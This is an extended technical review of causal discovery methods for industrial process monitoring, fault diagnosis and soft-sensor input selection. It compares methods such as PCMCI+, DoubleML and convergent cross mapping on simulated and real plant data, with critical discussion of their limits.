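Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Graph Spatial-Temporal Autoencoder for Reliable and Interpretable Process Monitoring*, build the graph into the monitoring model. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It uses the links in the graph to reconstruct short stretches of plant data, and it raises an alarm when T² or the squared prediction error exceeds its limit.

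The network first learns a separate graph of correlations for each stretch of time. A second stage then looks for one fixed graph that stays close to all of these, still allows good reconstruction, has few links and agrees with what engineers already know about the plant. The method assumes that causal relationships persist while other correlations come and go.

The reverse inference, that a persistent correlation is causal, is weaker. In Box's reactor, pressure and yield stay correlated through any change in the raw material as long as operators follow the same rule. Zhang and colleagues accept that the data must contain enough variation of the right kind, and they add engineers' knowledge because the data may not. Their Tennessee Eastman training set had only 960 samples of normal operation.

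In tests on 21 Tennessee Eastman faults, the causal version had an F1 of 0.896 for detecting faults rather than links, compared with 0.822 for a similar autoencoder with changing correlation graphs. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied randomly, the causal version raised the alarm in 96% of faulty samples and the correlation version in 63%. Some of the overall gain may come from a more sensitive alarm, because the causal version's false alarm rate was about 6%, compared with about 1% for the correlation version. The causal version barely detected a sudden change in the temperature of feed D, raising the alarm in 18% of the faulty samples and 13% of the normal samples before them.

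Zhang and colleagues also used data from a working air separation plant at a Chinese steelmaker, with 13 variables and three episodes in which nitrogen blocked the argon column. The causal version detected all three and scored 0.820, against 0.793 for the best rival. The score fell to 0.737 when a random graph replaced the engineers' knowledge. Four of the seven rival methods scored higher than that, although Zhang and colleagues say the result is still better than the rivals'.

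To trace the third blockage, they marked the eight variables that the model reconstructed badly, then searched the learned graph for a connected part that contained all eight and as few normal variables as possible. The variable at the upstream end of that part, the pressure on the nitrogen side of a condenser, was the true origin of the fault. It had also been the first to look abnormal, so an engineer might have found it from the timing alone. This result is encouraging, but one fault is not enough to tell how often the method would be right. If a fault starts in something nobody measures, the search can only find a measured variable that the fault affected.

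The evidence that the learned graph is causal is weaker. The graph includes 3 of the 4 links that the engineers knew to exist and omits 48 of the 49 that they had ruled out, but training had rewarded the network for matching those same 53 judgements. About 100 other possible links, where discovery would have added to what the engineers knew, were not checked.

Methods that work well on the simulator may also perform poorly on real equipment. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested fault detectors on data from a pilot-scale distillation plant. Average scores were far below those reported for Tennessee Eastman, and simple methods often did as well as complex ones.

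### Why an attribution is not a cause

Many engineers first ask which inputs a fault detector relied on. SHAP is a widely used method for working this out, one prediction at a time. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the inputs one by one, recording how much each changes the output. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders to get each input's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

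In Box's reactor, the fitted model has a slope of −1.2, so it predicts a yield 2.4 below average for a batch with pressure 2 units above average. SHAP attributes this whole difference to pressure. That is correct for the model but not for the plant, where pressure has no effect on the yield.

In a controlled plant, an attribution can point to the controller's response instead of the fault. If the cooling water to the Tennessee Eastman reactor suddenly gets warmer, the controller increases the water flow, which keeps the reactor temperature near its setpoint. A detector can identify the fault from the high flow, so the flow gets a large SHAP value. An operator who mistook the high flow for the cause and reduced it would overheat the reactor.

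Dos Santos and colleagues combined SHAP with causal discovery on this process. They trained fault detectors on 52 variables, ranked the variables by SHAP and kept the top 10. A neural network with these 10 inputs was as accurate as one with all 52, at 87%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives normal and faulty samples equal weight, was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the network with all 52.

They then ran five causal discovery algorithms on the 10 variables and the fault indicator. They report that the graphs agree strikingly with SHAP, since cooling and stripper variables are central in both. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because they had used SHAP to choose the 10 variables. The graphs differ from one another on where faults originate. One starts from the flow out of the stripper and another from the reactor's cooling water, while in a third, stripper temperature has the strongest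 direct effect.

A more basic problem is that these graphs have arrows from plant variables into the fault indicator. In the simulator, the researcher decides when a fault begins, so nothing in the plant can cause it, and all those arrows must be wrong. Reducing 52 variables to 10 also removes 42 possible common causes from the data, and three of the five algorithms assume that no common causes are missing. Dos Santos and colleagues reduced the number of variables partly because the 52-variable graph was too tangled to read, but a more readable graph does not help an operator if it shows the wrong variables.

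### Real plants with expert graphs

*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* reviews the field and attributes the limited practical use of causal discovery mainly to unrealistic datasets and inadequate metrics. Data from real plants are realistic, but someone has to supply the true causal graph to check the results against.

*Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson, 2023) provides one of the most detailed examples. It comes from a plant that cools helium to 4.5 degrees above absolute zero at the European Spallation Source, a research facility in Sweden. The data cover 233 measured variables, most sampled about 14 times a second, over three periods of two to four days each. Operators changed no settings within a period, but the settings differ between periods, so an algorithm can look for relationships that hold under different settings. Engineers who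 had worked extensively with the plant drew the causal graph, linking subsystems instead of individual sensors, and marked each link as strong or weak. Because the helium circulates, the graph contains a large cycle, although many algorithms assume that causal graphs have no cycles.

Mogensen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the graph is correct, and doubt that a plant this complex has a single correct graph. They advise readers not to give much weight to small differences between algorithms.

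Such choices can make a large difference, as they did for the food line. Menegozzo and colleagues knew the order of the machines but not how the variables within each machine affect each other, so they published two references, one with 83 links and one with 108 that also connects the variables within each machine. For the same recovered graphs, they calculated an average true positive rate across the algorithms of 0.20 with the smaller reference and 0.53 with the larger one.

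## Synthetic batch plants: eight discovery methods tested one difficulty at a time

When a simulator's causal graph is written into its program, the correct reference graph is known with certainty. Ziletti released such a simulator in November 2026 and used it to generate 1,190 batch plants. The methods under test had to find only the direct causes of one target, such as yield or quality, rather than the whole graph. This is closer to what an engineer needs after a bad batch.

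### How the generator builds a plant

Each plant records 20 or 40 variables over 25 to 200 batches of 512 time steps. On average, a plant's candidates are about three direct causes, seven ancestors, ten siblings and two or three descendants, so a candidate picked at random is a direct cause 13% of the time.

The target has two parts:

Y = √s × (effects of the direct causes) + √(1 − s) × (everything unrecorded)

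Both parts have variance 1, so the signal share s is the fraction of the variance in Y that the direct causes explain. Each effect arrives after a delay and follows one of four curves. It can be proportional to the cause, level off, peak at one value of the cause, or stay at zero until the cause passes a threshold.

Every direct cause shares an unrecorded confounder, such as the purity of a raw material, with a group of other variables, called siblings. From batch to batch, the confounder changes when the cause and its siblings rise and fall, and by how much. It also makes them drift together within a batch. Ancestors come from upstream links, which pass a change from one recorded variable to another after a delay. Downstream measurements respond to Y, including the part of Y that no recorded variable explains.

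Some plants also have a controller, which keeps one direct cause near its setpoint by moving an actuator to counter a disturbance. Joint effects are two direct causes multiplied together, so a higher vessel temperature may improve the product when the charge is large and harm it when the charge is small.

Ziletti can change the strength of each component separately. In the reference configuration, the direct causes explain 70% of the variance in Y, the confounders and upstream links are moderate, and there are no joint effects or controller. The other 118 configurations change one or more components. In a group of 23 configurations with combined difficulties, the signal is faint and the confounders, upstream links and downstream measurements are strong. In 13 of these, the causes also act only jointly.

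To check the variables' roles, Ziletti intervened on one plant from each configuration, rerunning the same batches with the same random noise and shifting one variable at a time. Shifting a direct cause or an ancestor changed Y, while shifting a sibling or a descendant left Y exactly the same. Simulated data can also accidentally reveal the causes, for example when variances grow along the causal arrows, but here ranking the candidates by variance put a direct cause first on only 9% of plants.

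### Correlation, PC and PCMCI+

All eight methods received data averaged over blocks of usually 32 time steps, similar to what a plant database would store. Lagged correlation ranks each candidate by its strongest correlation with Y over the last few blocks. Neither this method nor the Granger test, as Ziletti applied it, adjusts for the other candidates. The PC algorithm does, but Ziletti gave it only values from the same block, so it could not use time order.

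*Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) reports that PC can produce many false links when each value in a series closely resembles the last. It proposes PCMCI, which first selects likely causes and then tests each link while holding those causes constant. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends PCMCI to effects that occur within a single time step. Ziletti tested this extended method, PCMCI+.

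A small example shows how it works. Suppose that the temperature T of a vessel affects both its pressure P and the product quality Y, while pressure has no effect on quality:

- T(t) = 0.95 × T(t−1) + e₁(t)
- P(t) = T(t−1) + e₂(t)
- Y(t) = 0.95 × Y(t−1) + 0.4 × T(t−1) + e₃(t)

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The coefficients 0.95 and 0.4 come from one of Runge's examples. Temperature and pressure each have a correlation of 0.71 with quality one step later, so it is impossible to tell from these correlations which of them is the cause.

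A version of PC that uses earlier values would test the link from T(t−1) to Y(t) many times, holding different variables constant, and delete it if any test found the two independent. Holding T(t−2) constant leaves little variation in T(t−1) but a great deal in Y(t), and the remaining correlation is only 0.03. With 500 readings, a correlation must reach about 0.12 to be significant at the 1% level, so PC would delete the real link.

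PCMCI+ chooses more carefully what to hold constant:

1. It correlates Y(t) with every earlier value. The strongest is the previous quality, Y(t−1).
2. It holds Y(t−1) constant. The correlation with Y(t) is now 0.69 for T(t−1) and 0.57 for P(t−1), so both remain.
3. It holds the two strongest candidates constant, Y(t−1) and T(t−1). Pressure drops to 0. To test T(t−1) itself, it uses Y(t−1) and T(t−2) instead, and the correlation is 0.37, well above the threshold.
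4. It tests links within the same time step. P(t) and Y(t) have a correlation of 0.68 because both depend on T(t−1). Holding the earlier causes of both variables constant leaves only e₂ and e₃, which are unrelated.

Only the previous temperature and the previous quality remain as causes of Y(t), which is correct. Step 3 succeeds where PC fails because holding the previous quality constant removes the slow variation that hid the effect.

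When an effect is faster than the sampling, time order cannot show its direction, but a variable's own past sometimes can. Suppose temperature T(t) and quality Y(t) remain linked. If T(t−1) is related to Y(t) and the relationship disappears after conditioning on T(t), temperature affects quality. If quality affected temperature instead, T(t−1) and Y(t) would be unrelated until the analysis conditioned on T(t). Ziletti's runs of PCMCI+ did not need this step because they searched only for links into the target.

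### DYNOTEARS, VARLiNGAM and SpaceTime

These methods fit a model of the data and infer the causes from it. *DYNOTEARS* (2020) models each variable as a weighted sum of the others, using both current and earlier values. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and forbids weights that would make the graph cyclic. A candidate counts as a cause of Y if its weight exceeds 0.3 for current values or 0.1 for earlier ones.

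VARLiNGAM, which Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, also uses weighted sums, but it finds the direction of same-time effects from the shape of the noise. Suppose that x and n are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and y = x + n. The error in predicting y from x is n, which is unrelated to x. The best linear prediction of x from y is y/2, and its error is 0 when y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when y is 0. This error depends on y, so the arrow must run from x to y. If x and n followed normal distributions, the errors would be independent in both directions and the method could not tell which way the arrow runs. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, also assume that there are no unobserved confounders. Ziletti's generator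 has normally distributed noise and many unobserved confounders, which puts VARLiNGAM at a disadvantage.

*SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025) compares graphs by description length, the number of bits needed to store the model and the data's deviations from it. The search starts with an empty graph, repeatedly adds the link that saves the most bits, and then removes links that have become unnecessary. Effects can be joint, follow flexible curves and differ between datasets. Ziletti treated every batch as a separate dataset.

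### DoubleML

DoubleML estimates the size of one effect at a time. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from two equations:

- y = θx + g(w) + n
- x = m(w) + v

Here x is the candidate, w stands for all the other variables and θ is the effect of x on y. The functions g and m can have any shape. One machine-learning model predicts y from w and another predicts x from w. The engineer then regresses the errors of the first model on the errors of the second, and the slope is an estimate of θ.

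In Box's reactor with the invented numbers above, pressure is x = 2u + e and yield is y = −3u + n. If the plant records the impurity u, perfect models of pressure and yield based on u leave the residuals e and n. These are unrelated, so the estimated effect of pressure is 0, which is correct. If each model captures only 90% of the impurity's influence, the residuals are 0.2u + e and −0.3u + n, and the slope is −0.06/1.04, or about −0.06. If each captures 99%, the slope is about −0.0006. Improving both models tenfold reduces the bias about a hundredfold because the bias depends on the product of their errors. Removing the impurity's influence from yield alone would leave a bias of −0.12 at 90% and −0.012 at 99%.

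Chernozhukov and colleagues also fit the models on one part of the data and compute the errors on another, then swap the parts. Otherwise a flexible model would partly fit the noise in its training data, which can bias the slope. Ziletti applied the method to each candidate in turn, using decision trees for both models, and selected the candidates whose effects were statistically significant.

### Long lists, wrong answers and empty lists

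In the reference configuration, correlation selected 18.2 of the 19 candidates on average, and the Granger test selected 17.1. Almost every variable in these plants is correlated with the target, so an engineer can learn hardly anything from such a list. PCMCI+, DoubleML and SpaceTime selected between one and three candidates, and their lists were 5.7, 4.7 and 6.3 times as precise as a random list.

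The order of the candidates also matters, because an engineer will probably investigate the top one first. The table shows the percentage of plants for which each method's top candidate was right, its top candidate was wrong, or its list was empty. Ziletti reports the percentages for right answers and empty lists, and the wrong answers are the remainder.

| Method | All plants: right | Wrong | Empty | Combined difficulties: right | Wrong | Empty |
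|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 64 | 36 | 0 | 16 | 84 | 0 |
| Granger | 79 | 11 | 10 | 48 | 21 | 31 |
| PC | 25 | 75 | 0 | 13 | 87 | 0 |
| PCMCI+ | 78 | 12 | 10 | 41 | 28 | 31 |
| DYNOTEARS | 28 | 0 | 72 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| VARLiNGAM | 66 | 29 | 5 | 12 | 78 | 10 |
| SpaceTime | 63 | 21 | 16 | 41 | 46 | 13 |
| DoubleML | 67 | 6 | 27 | 19 | 14 | 67 |

Under the combined difficulties, PCMCI+ and SpaceTime were right equally often, but SpaceTime was wrong on 46% of plants and PCMCI+ on 28%. DoubleML was right less than half as often as either, mainly because it usually selected nothing. The Granger test was right most often, but its lists averaged 7.4 candidates, compared with 1.2 for PCMCI+, and the difference between the two methods' scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

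If a method picks the wrong variable, the engineer may run a plant trial of several batches at a changed setting and perhaps spoil some product. If the trial shows no effect, the engineer at least learns that the method was wrong. It is worse if something else improves during the trial, because the plant may then adopt a useless setting. An engineer who only monitors the wrong variable, without running a trial, may never discover the mistake.

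An empty list gives the engineer no help in choosing which variable to try first. If 3 of 19 candidates are direct causes, trying them in random order takes five trials on average to find one. The main danger is concluding from an empty list that no recorded variable matters. Every plant in this benchmark has at least one recorded direct cause, so that conclusion would always be wrong here. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a method returns an empty list when it should, as in a plant where the real cause is not recorded.

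Whether a method returns an empty list also depends on its threshold. DYNOTEARS selected nothing on 72% of plants, but it ranked the candidates as well as PCMCI+ did. With thresholds ten times lower, it put a direct cause first on 85% of plants, and 73% of its selections were correct. Tightening the significance level of PCMCI+ from 0.05 to 0.001 raised its precision from 0.69 to 0.89 but tripled the share of empty lists to 30%. An engineer who gets an empty list should therefore still look at the ranking, although Ziletti could check the thresholds against known answers, which an engineer at a real plant doesn't have.

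### One difficulty at a time

The next table gives the number of plants, out of ten, on which each method ranked a direct cause first. Each plant has 200 batches and 20 recorded variables unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Configuration | Correlation | Granger | PCMCI+ | SpaceTime | DoubleML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Strong confounding | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
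| Faint signal (10% of variance) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Sensor error (half of variance) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Tight controller | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 25 batches | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Strong confounding, 25 batches | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Combined, without joint effects | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Combined, causes act only jointly | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

**Confounding.** Strong confounders make the siblings of an important cause more closely related to Y than a weaker cause is. PCMCI+ and DoubleML perform well because they hold the important cause constant, after which its siblings add no information about Y.

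**Faint signal.** When the direct causes explain only 10% of the variance in Y, their combined correlation with Y is at most √0.1, or 0.32. A downstream measurement that shares a quarter of its variance with Y has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Ranking by correlation therefore put a downstream measurement first on all ten plants. PCMCI+ and the Granger test did much better because they use the delay between Y and the downstream measurements. DoubleML returned five correct lists and five empty ones. SpaceTime returned nothing on six plants and a wrong answer on four, because including a weak cause shortens the encoding of the data by too few bits to justify a link.

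**Joint effects.** If Y depends on the product of two independent causes that vary symmetrically around zero, its correlation with each cause alone is zero, because raising one cause increases Y when the other is positive and decreases it when the other is negative. DoubleML estimates the average effect, so it selected nothing on six of the ten plants where the causes acted only jointly. SpaceTime can represent products and was right on nine. In the last two rows of the table, adding joint effects to the other difficulties reduced DoubleML from 8 correct plants to 1 and PCMCI+ from 7 to 4, but made no difference to SpaceTime. PCMCI+ did poorly partly because Ziletti used it with a linear test. Runge also describes a nonlinear test, but it is far slower and seems to work poorly with many strongly autocorrelated variables.

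**Sensor error.** Noisy readings of a cause weaken the adjustment, as they did for the impurity in Box's reactor. Let r be the correlation between a sibling and the true cause, q the correlation between the cause and Y, and z the share of noise in the variance of the cause's readings. Holding the reading constant leaves a correlation between the sibling and Y of

zrq/√((1 − (1 − z)r²)(1 − (1 − z)q²))

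With r = 0.6 and q = 0.8, this is 0 for a perfect sensor, 0.09 if noise makes up a tenth of the variance, and 0.32 if it makes up half. More data makes the false link more statistically significant. In the benchmark, the precision of PCMCI+ fell from 0.79 to 0.64 when noise made up a tenth of the variance, and to 0.47 when it made up half. Its first answers stayed almost as good, so sensor error mostly adds wrong variables further down the list. SpaceTime instead returned an empty list on most of the plants where it did not find a cause.

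**Control.** A tight controller did surprisingly little harm, but the test is easier than a real control loop in several ways. Only one direct cause is under control, and a method gets full credit for finding a different one. The setpoint follows the recipe, so even a perfectly controlled cause varies between batches. Ziletti also excludes the actuator from the candidates, because an engineer would know it from the control diagram, and excludes the disturbance when the controller is on. The actuator and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999 in Kennaway's simulation, so the benchmark does not test the case that worried Kennaway most.

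**Number of batches.** Adjusting for other variables requires more data. With 25 batches instead of 200, PCMCI+ and DoubleML got worse, while correlation hardly changed. When confounding was also strong, PCMCI+ and DoubleML each found a direct cause on only three plants, while correlation found one on six. An engineer with two dozen batches of a new product may therefore do better with a simple correlation ranking, as long as they remember how many of the ranked variables will be siblings.

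### Which wrong variables the methods select

The generator records each candidate's role, so Ziletti could classify the wrong selections. Correlation ranked a descendant first on 33% of all plants, a bad mistake for an engineer looking for a setting to change. The Granger test did this on 1%, and most of the variables it wrongly ranked first were ancestors one step upstream of a direct cause.

PC appears especially prone to selecting descendants, which made up 55% of its wrong selections, but the scoring exaggerates this. Ziletti counted a candidate as selected if PC linked it to Y in either direction, so a correct arrow from Y to a downstream measurement also counted as a mistake. The result is a reason for caution when using PC without time order to list a target's neighbours, but it is weaker evidence of how well PC directs its arrows.

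Counting ancestors as wrong is also stricter than many engineers would need. Changing an ancestor still changes the target, and in practice the ancestor may be the easier variable to change. Ancestors made up 54% of the wrong selections for PCMCI+, 51% for SpaceTime and 64% for DoubleML. If they were counted as correct, roughly 85% of the variables each method selected would have been real causes of the target.

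Averaging explains some of the remaining errors. A cause can vary within a 32-step block, and holding its block average constant does not remove that variation. A variable that closely follows or drives the cause can then still carry information about Y. By Ziletti's linear test, this and other problems made 9% of the wrong candidates impossible to rule out, compared with 2% at a resolution of four steps. Such candidates made up 32% of PCMCI+'s wrong selections and 40% of DoubleML's. A plant that stores only long averages may be discarding the detail needed to tell such variables from the causes.

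### What the plants leave out

The most important omission is the kind of confounding in Box's reactor, where the unmeasured impurity lowered the yield directly. In Ziletti's plants, a confounder can affect the target only through a recorded direct cause, so holding the direct causes constant always removes the false association if the sensors are accurate. Ziletti designed the plants this way so that a method could, in principle, distinguish every wrong candidate from the direct causes. The methods would therefore probably score lower on a plant where an unmeasured raw-material property affects quality directly.

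The same choice explains why PCMCI+ did so well even though the plants violate one of its assumptions. Runge assumes that there are no hidden common causes, but in a reference plant at least 189 of the 190 pairs of recorded variables share one. These hidden causes would badly distort a graph of the whole plant, but they matter much less for finding the causes of Y because none of them acts on Y directly. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes LPCMCI, a variant that allows for hidden confounders. It would be an obvious method to try on plants like Box's, but it was not among the eight tested.

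Ten plants per configuration is a small sample. A method with a true success rate of 80% would succeed on all ten about 11% of the time and on seven or fewer about 32% of the time, so many of the smaller differences in the table above could be due to chance. The 1,190 plants are also less varied than their number suggests, because the same ten underlying structures recur across the configurations. Ziletti calculates the uncertainty from those ten structures. Each method used one set of hyperparameters throughout, and all the methods used the same averaged data.

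The synthetic plants imitate the causal structure of a batch process but not its physics, so they contain no energy balances or reaction rates. Ziletti compared their difficulty with that of three public datasets, including the Tennessee Eastman process and the food line. Direct causes were about as easy to detect in the public datasets as in the synthetic plants, but the public datasets had more variables that resembled a cause than most of the synthetic configurations did. The results under combined difficulties may therefore be a better guide to a real plant than the reference results.

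## Soft sensors whose inputs are chosen for causal reasons

A list of likely direct causes can help even an engineer who doesn't plan to change any setting. Many researchers now use such lists to choose soft-sensor inputs, hoping the estimates will stay accurate for longer.

### Why soft sensors lose accuracy

Engineers usually fit a soft sensor to few laboratory results. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a plant may sample a quality variable only once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Operating conditions later change with demand and raw-material prices, and a sensor developed under one set of conditions may do badly under another. Cao and colleagues also mention changes in the surroundings, such as air temperature, which can alter the viscosity of a fluid and so the rate of a reaction.

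A soft sensor's inputs determine which changes make its estimates less accurate. In the small batch reactor described earlier, an impurity warms the vessel and releases gas, but only the vessel temperature affects the yield. Suppose one soft sensor estimates the yield from the vent gas and another from the vessel temperature.

| Change in the plant | Estimate from vent gas | Estimate from vessel temperature |
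|---|---|---|
| New supplier, twice as much gas for the same heat | too high | still right |
| Hotter feed, to reach a new operating point | too low | right if the fitted curve holds at higher temperatures |
| Controller retuned to hold the vessel temperature steady | varies with the gas, although the yield hardly varies | still right |
| Thermometer drifts upwards (no temperature controller) | still right | too high |
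| Catalyst ages | too high | too high |

Engineers can retrain a failing sensor on recent data, but a more popular remedy is bias updating, which shifts the estimates towards the latest laboratory results. This corrects a constant error but not a wrong slope. Suppose that the old supplier's gas flow averaged 10 units and that each extra unit went with one extra point of yield. With the new supplier the flow averages 20 but the average yield is the same, so the old formula overestimates it by 10 points. Bias updating removes this error once a few laboratory results have arrived. But each extra unit now goes with only half a point of yield, and the sensor still predicts a full point.

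### The argument for causal inputs, and its limits

The changes in the first three rows of the table illustrate the argument for causal inputs, because they don't alter how the vessel temperature affects the yield. An ageing catalyst does alter that effect, and a drifting thermometer makes the recorded temperature differ from the true one.

Causal relationships can also change as part of normal production. *Causality-driven Sequence Segmentation for Enhancing Multiphase Industrial Process Data Analysis* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides a process into phases and learns a separate causal graph and soft sensor for each. The program fits a predictive model to the start of a phase and extends the phase until the model no longer fits. In a penicillin fermentation, the resulting breakpoints agreed well with the known reaction mechanisms. But the criterion for ending a phase also includes the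 change in each variable's average, so a large setpoint change could start a new phase even if every causal relationship stayed the same.

A more basic objection is that an effect of the target may be a better input than its causes. Let the target be y = x + n, where x is a recorded direct cause and n is the sum of all unrecorded influences, and let both have variance 1. A downstream instrument reads m = y + e, where e has variance 0.1. Estimating y from x gives an error variance of 1, because x carries no information about n. The best linear estimate of y from m has an error variance of 0.095.

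If x then rises by 3 units on average, the error of the first estimate stays at 1 and the error of the second rises to 0.116. The downstream reading becomes the worse input only if its own relationship with the target changes, for example if the instrument drifts by more than about one unit. Engineers use an effect as an input in this way when they estimate a liquid's composition from its boiling temperature. The example fits MacGregor and Cinar's view that soft sensors need no causal model, at least while the instruments are well maintained.

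Cao and colleagues propose two measures for comparing soft sensors across changing operating conditions. The average error is the mean of a sensor's root-mean-square errors under the different conditions, and the stability error is their standard deviation. Errors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 under three conditions give an average error of 1.1 and a stability error of 0.1. An engineer needs both measures because a sensor that is equally inaccurate under all conditions has a stability error of zero.

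They also claim, mistakenly, that a mathematical property called uniform stability limits the stability error. A learning method has this property if replacing one training sample hardly changes the model's errors. A sensor that always reports 50% purity is perfectly stable in this sense because it ignores its training data, but its error is small when the purity is near 50% and large when it is near 90%.

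### Convergent cross mapping

*Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, January 2026) is one of the most detailed recent proposals. It builds on convergent cross mapping, a method of looking for traces of a cause in the record of its effect. If the feed concentration influences the concentration in a reactor, it should be possible to estimate the feed concentration from the reactor's recent history.

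The method describes each moment by the last E readings of the effect. It finds the E + 1 other moments with the most similar readings and averages the values of the suspected cause at those moments, with more weight on closer matches. For example, with E = 2, the three best matches might be at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Each match gets a weight proportional to exp(−distance/smallest distance), which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the feed concentrations at those moments were 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0, the estimate is 5.19.

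The program repeats this for every moment in the record. The correlation between the estimated and the actual feed concentrations is the strength of the link from feed to reactor. If the link is genuine, its strength should settle at a stable value as the record gets longer, which is why the method is called "convergent".

Chen and colleagues argue that cross mapping suits plants, where the variables depend on each other, better than the Granger test. The Granger test measures only how much the past of a cause improves predictions of its effect beyond those made from the effect's own past. In their stirred-tank reactor, earlier reactor concentrations already contain most of the information in older feed readings, so the Granger strength of the feed fell steeply as the delay grew, although the feed kept influencing the reactor. Cross mapping uses that stored information, and the influence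 it measured was strong at short delays, weaker at longer ones and eventually absent.

The same property makes the method vulnerable to hidden common causes. If an unrecorded impurity drives both the vent gas and the yield, the yield's history may contain enough information to estimate the impurity. If the gas follows the impurity closely, that history can also be used to estimate the gas, so cross mapping may indicate a causal link from gas to yield that doesn't exist.

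### Delays, indirect links and the final inputs

To find delays, Chen and colleagues repeat the calculation with the cause shifted back by 1 to 100 steps and look for peaks in the strength. They also try negative delays, because when a cause drives its effect very strongly, the two move almost in step and each seems to cause the other. A peak at a negative delay would mean that the supposed cause came after its effect, so they treat that link as false and look for another peak at a delay of zero or more.

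A second version of the method tries to remove indirect links. In the small reactor, any trace of the feed temperature in the yield's history arrived through the vessel temperature, so an estimate of the feed from the vessel's history should make the estimate from the yield's history redundant. The method measures this with a partial correlation. If the actual feed temperature has a correlation of 0.8 with the estimate from yield and 0.9 with the estimate from vessel temperature, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, the strength of the direct link drops from 0.8 to

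(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85)/√((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15

With more variables, the program adjusts for all of them at once. Partial correlation is a linear measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that strong nonlinear confounding can bias the result. The program can adjust only for recorded variables, so it cannot remove the false link from the vent gas.

The last step is to choose a strength threshold. For each candidate, the program takes every variable's past readings from its causal delay onwards, for as long as their strength stays above the threshold. It fits a partial least squares model to these readings and keeps the threshold whose model has the smallest validation error. The strengths therefore rank the readings, but predictive accuracy determines how many the soft sensor uses.

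Chen and colleagues tested the method on two artificial systems whose equations they knew. In a chain of four variables with little measurement noise, the direct version correctly kept only the last link into the target. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the version that includes indirect links ranked the first variable in the chain above the true direct cause, and at 0.1 both versions failed. The other system, which they call a fork, has two causes of one effect. Neither system contains a common cause of two variables, the pattern in Box's reactor.

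### Tests on a debutanizer and a stirred tank

Chen and colleagues used two datasets. The first comes from a debutanizer, the distillation column on which Liu and colleagues tested their gradient method. The soft sensor estimates the butane left in the bottom product, because gas chromatography takes too long for control. It has seven inputs, and the last 598 of the 2,194 samples were kept for testing. The second dataset has 2,400 samples from a stirred-tank reactor, with 800 for testing, and the sensor estimates the reactant concentration from nine inputs. Chen and colleagues call both cases real-world but name no plant for the reactor, which may be a simulation.

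Taking 100 past readings of each input variable gives 700 possible inputs for the debutanizer and 900 for the reactor. Chen and colleagues fitted partial least squares models using all of these inputs and using the subsets chosen by seven selection methods. Conditional mutual information measures how much a variable reduces uncertainty about the target once other variables are known. Transfer entropy is a nonlinear counterpart of the Granger test. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the test data as fractions of the target's full range.

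| How the inputs were chosen | Debutanizer: average | Worst | Reactor: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past readings | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| Correlation | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Random forest | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Granger test | 0.119 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.145 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
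| Cross mapping, all links | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| Cross mapping, direct links | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

Cross mapping with all links had the lowest average error on both datasets, 6.5% below the best existing method on the debutanizer and 11.3% below it on the reactor. The version with direct links had the smallest worst-case error, and its results varied much less. Three neural networks that process past values in sequence did worse on the debutanizer than partial least squares with all 700 inputs, probably because there was too little data to train them.

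"Average" and "worst" here refer to results across different splits of the same record. Chen and colleagues moved the boundary between the debutanizer's training and validation data one sample at a time, over 101 positions, and always tested on the same final 598 samples. Their stability figures therefore measure sensitivity to the engineer's arbitrary choice of split, not to new operating conditions. A single test condition gives no stability error under the definition in the review by Cao and colleagues.

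The 101 splits also share nearly all their data. Chen and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸ from a test that treats the splits as independent, but each plant effectively provides only one comparison. They averaged only over the larger training sets, starting at about the size where the direct version's performance on the test data had stabilized.

The test data were the last part of each record, and Chen and colleagues describe both processes as relatively smooth and stationary, so it is not clear that the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. The results show that the method chose good inputs for predicting the next stretch of much the same operation.

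### Was causality responsible for the gain?

Any sensible method of discarding most of 700 overlapping inputs should reduce overfitting, whether or not it keeps the causes. Selecting inputs by correlation alone achieved about 70% of the total improvement over using all readings, on both the debutanizer and the reactor. The size of the gain also depended on the regression method. When Chen and colleagues replaced partial least squares with an untuned nonlinear method, the best causal selection beat the full set of debutanizer inputs by 6% instead of 19%.

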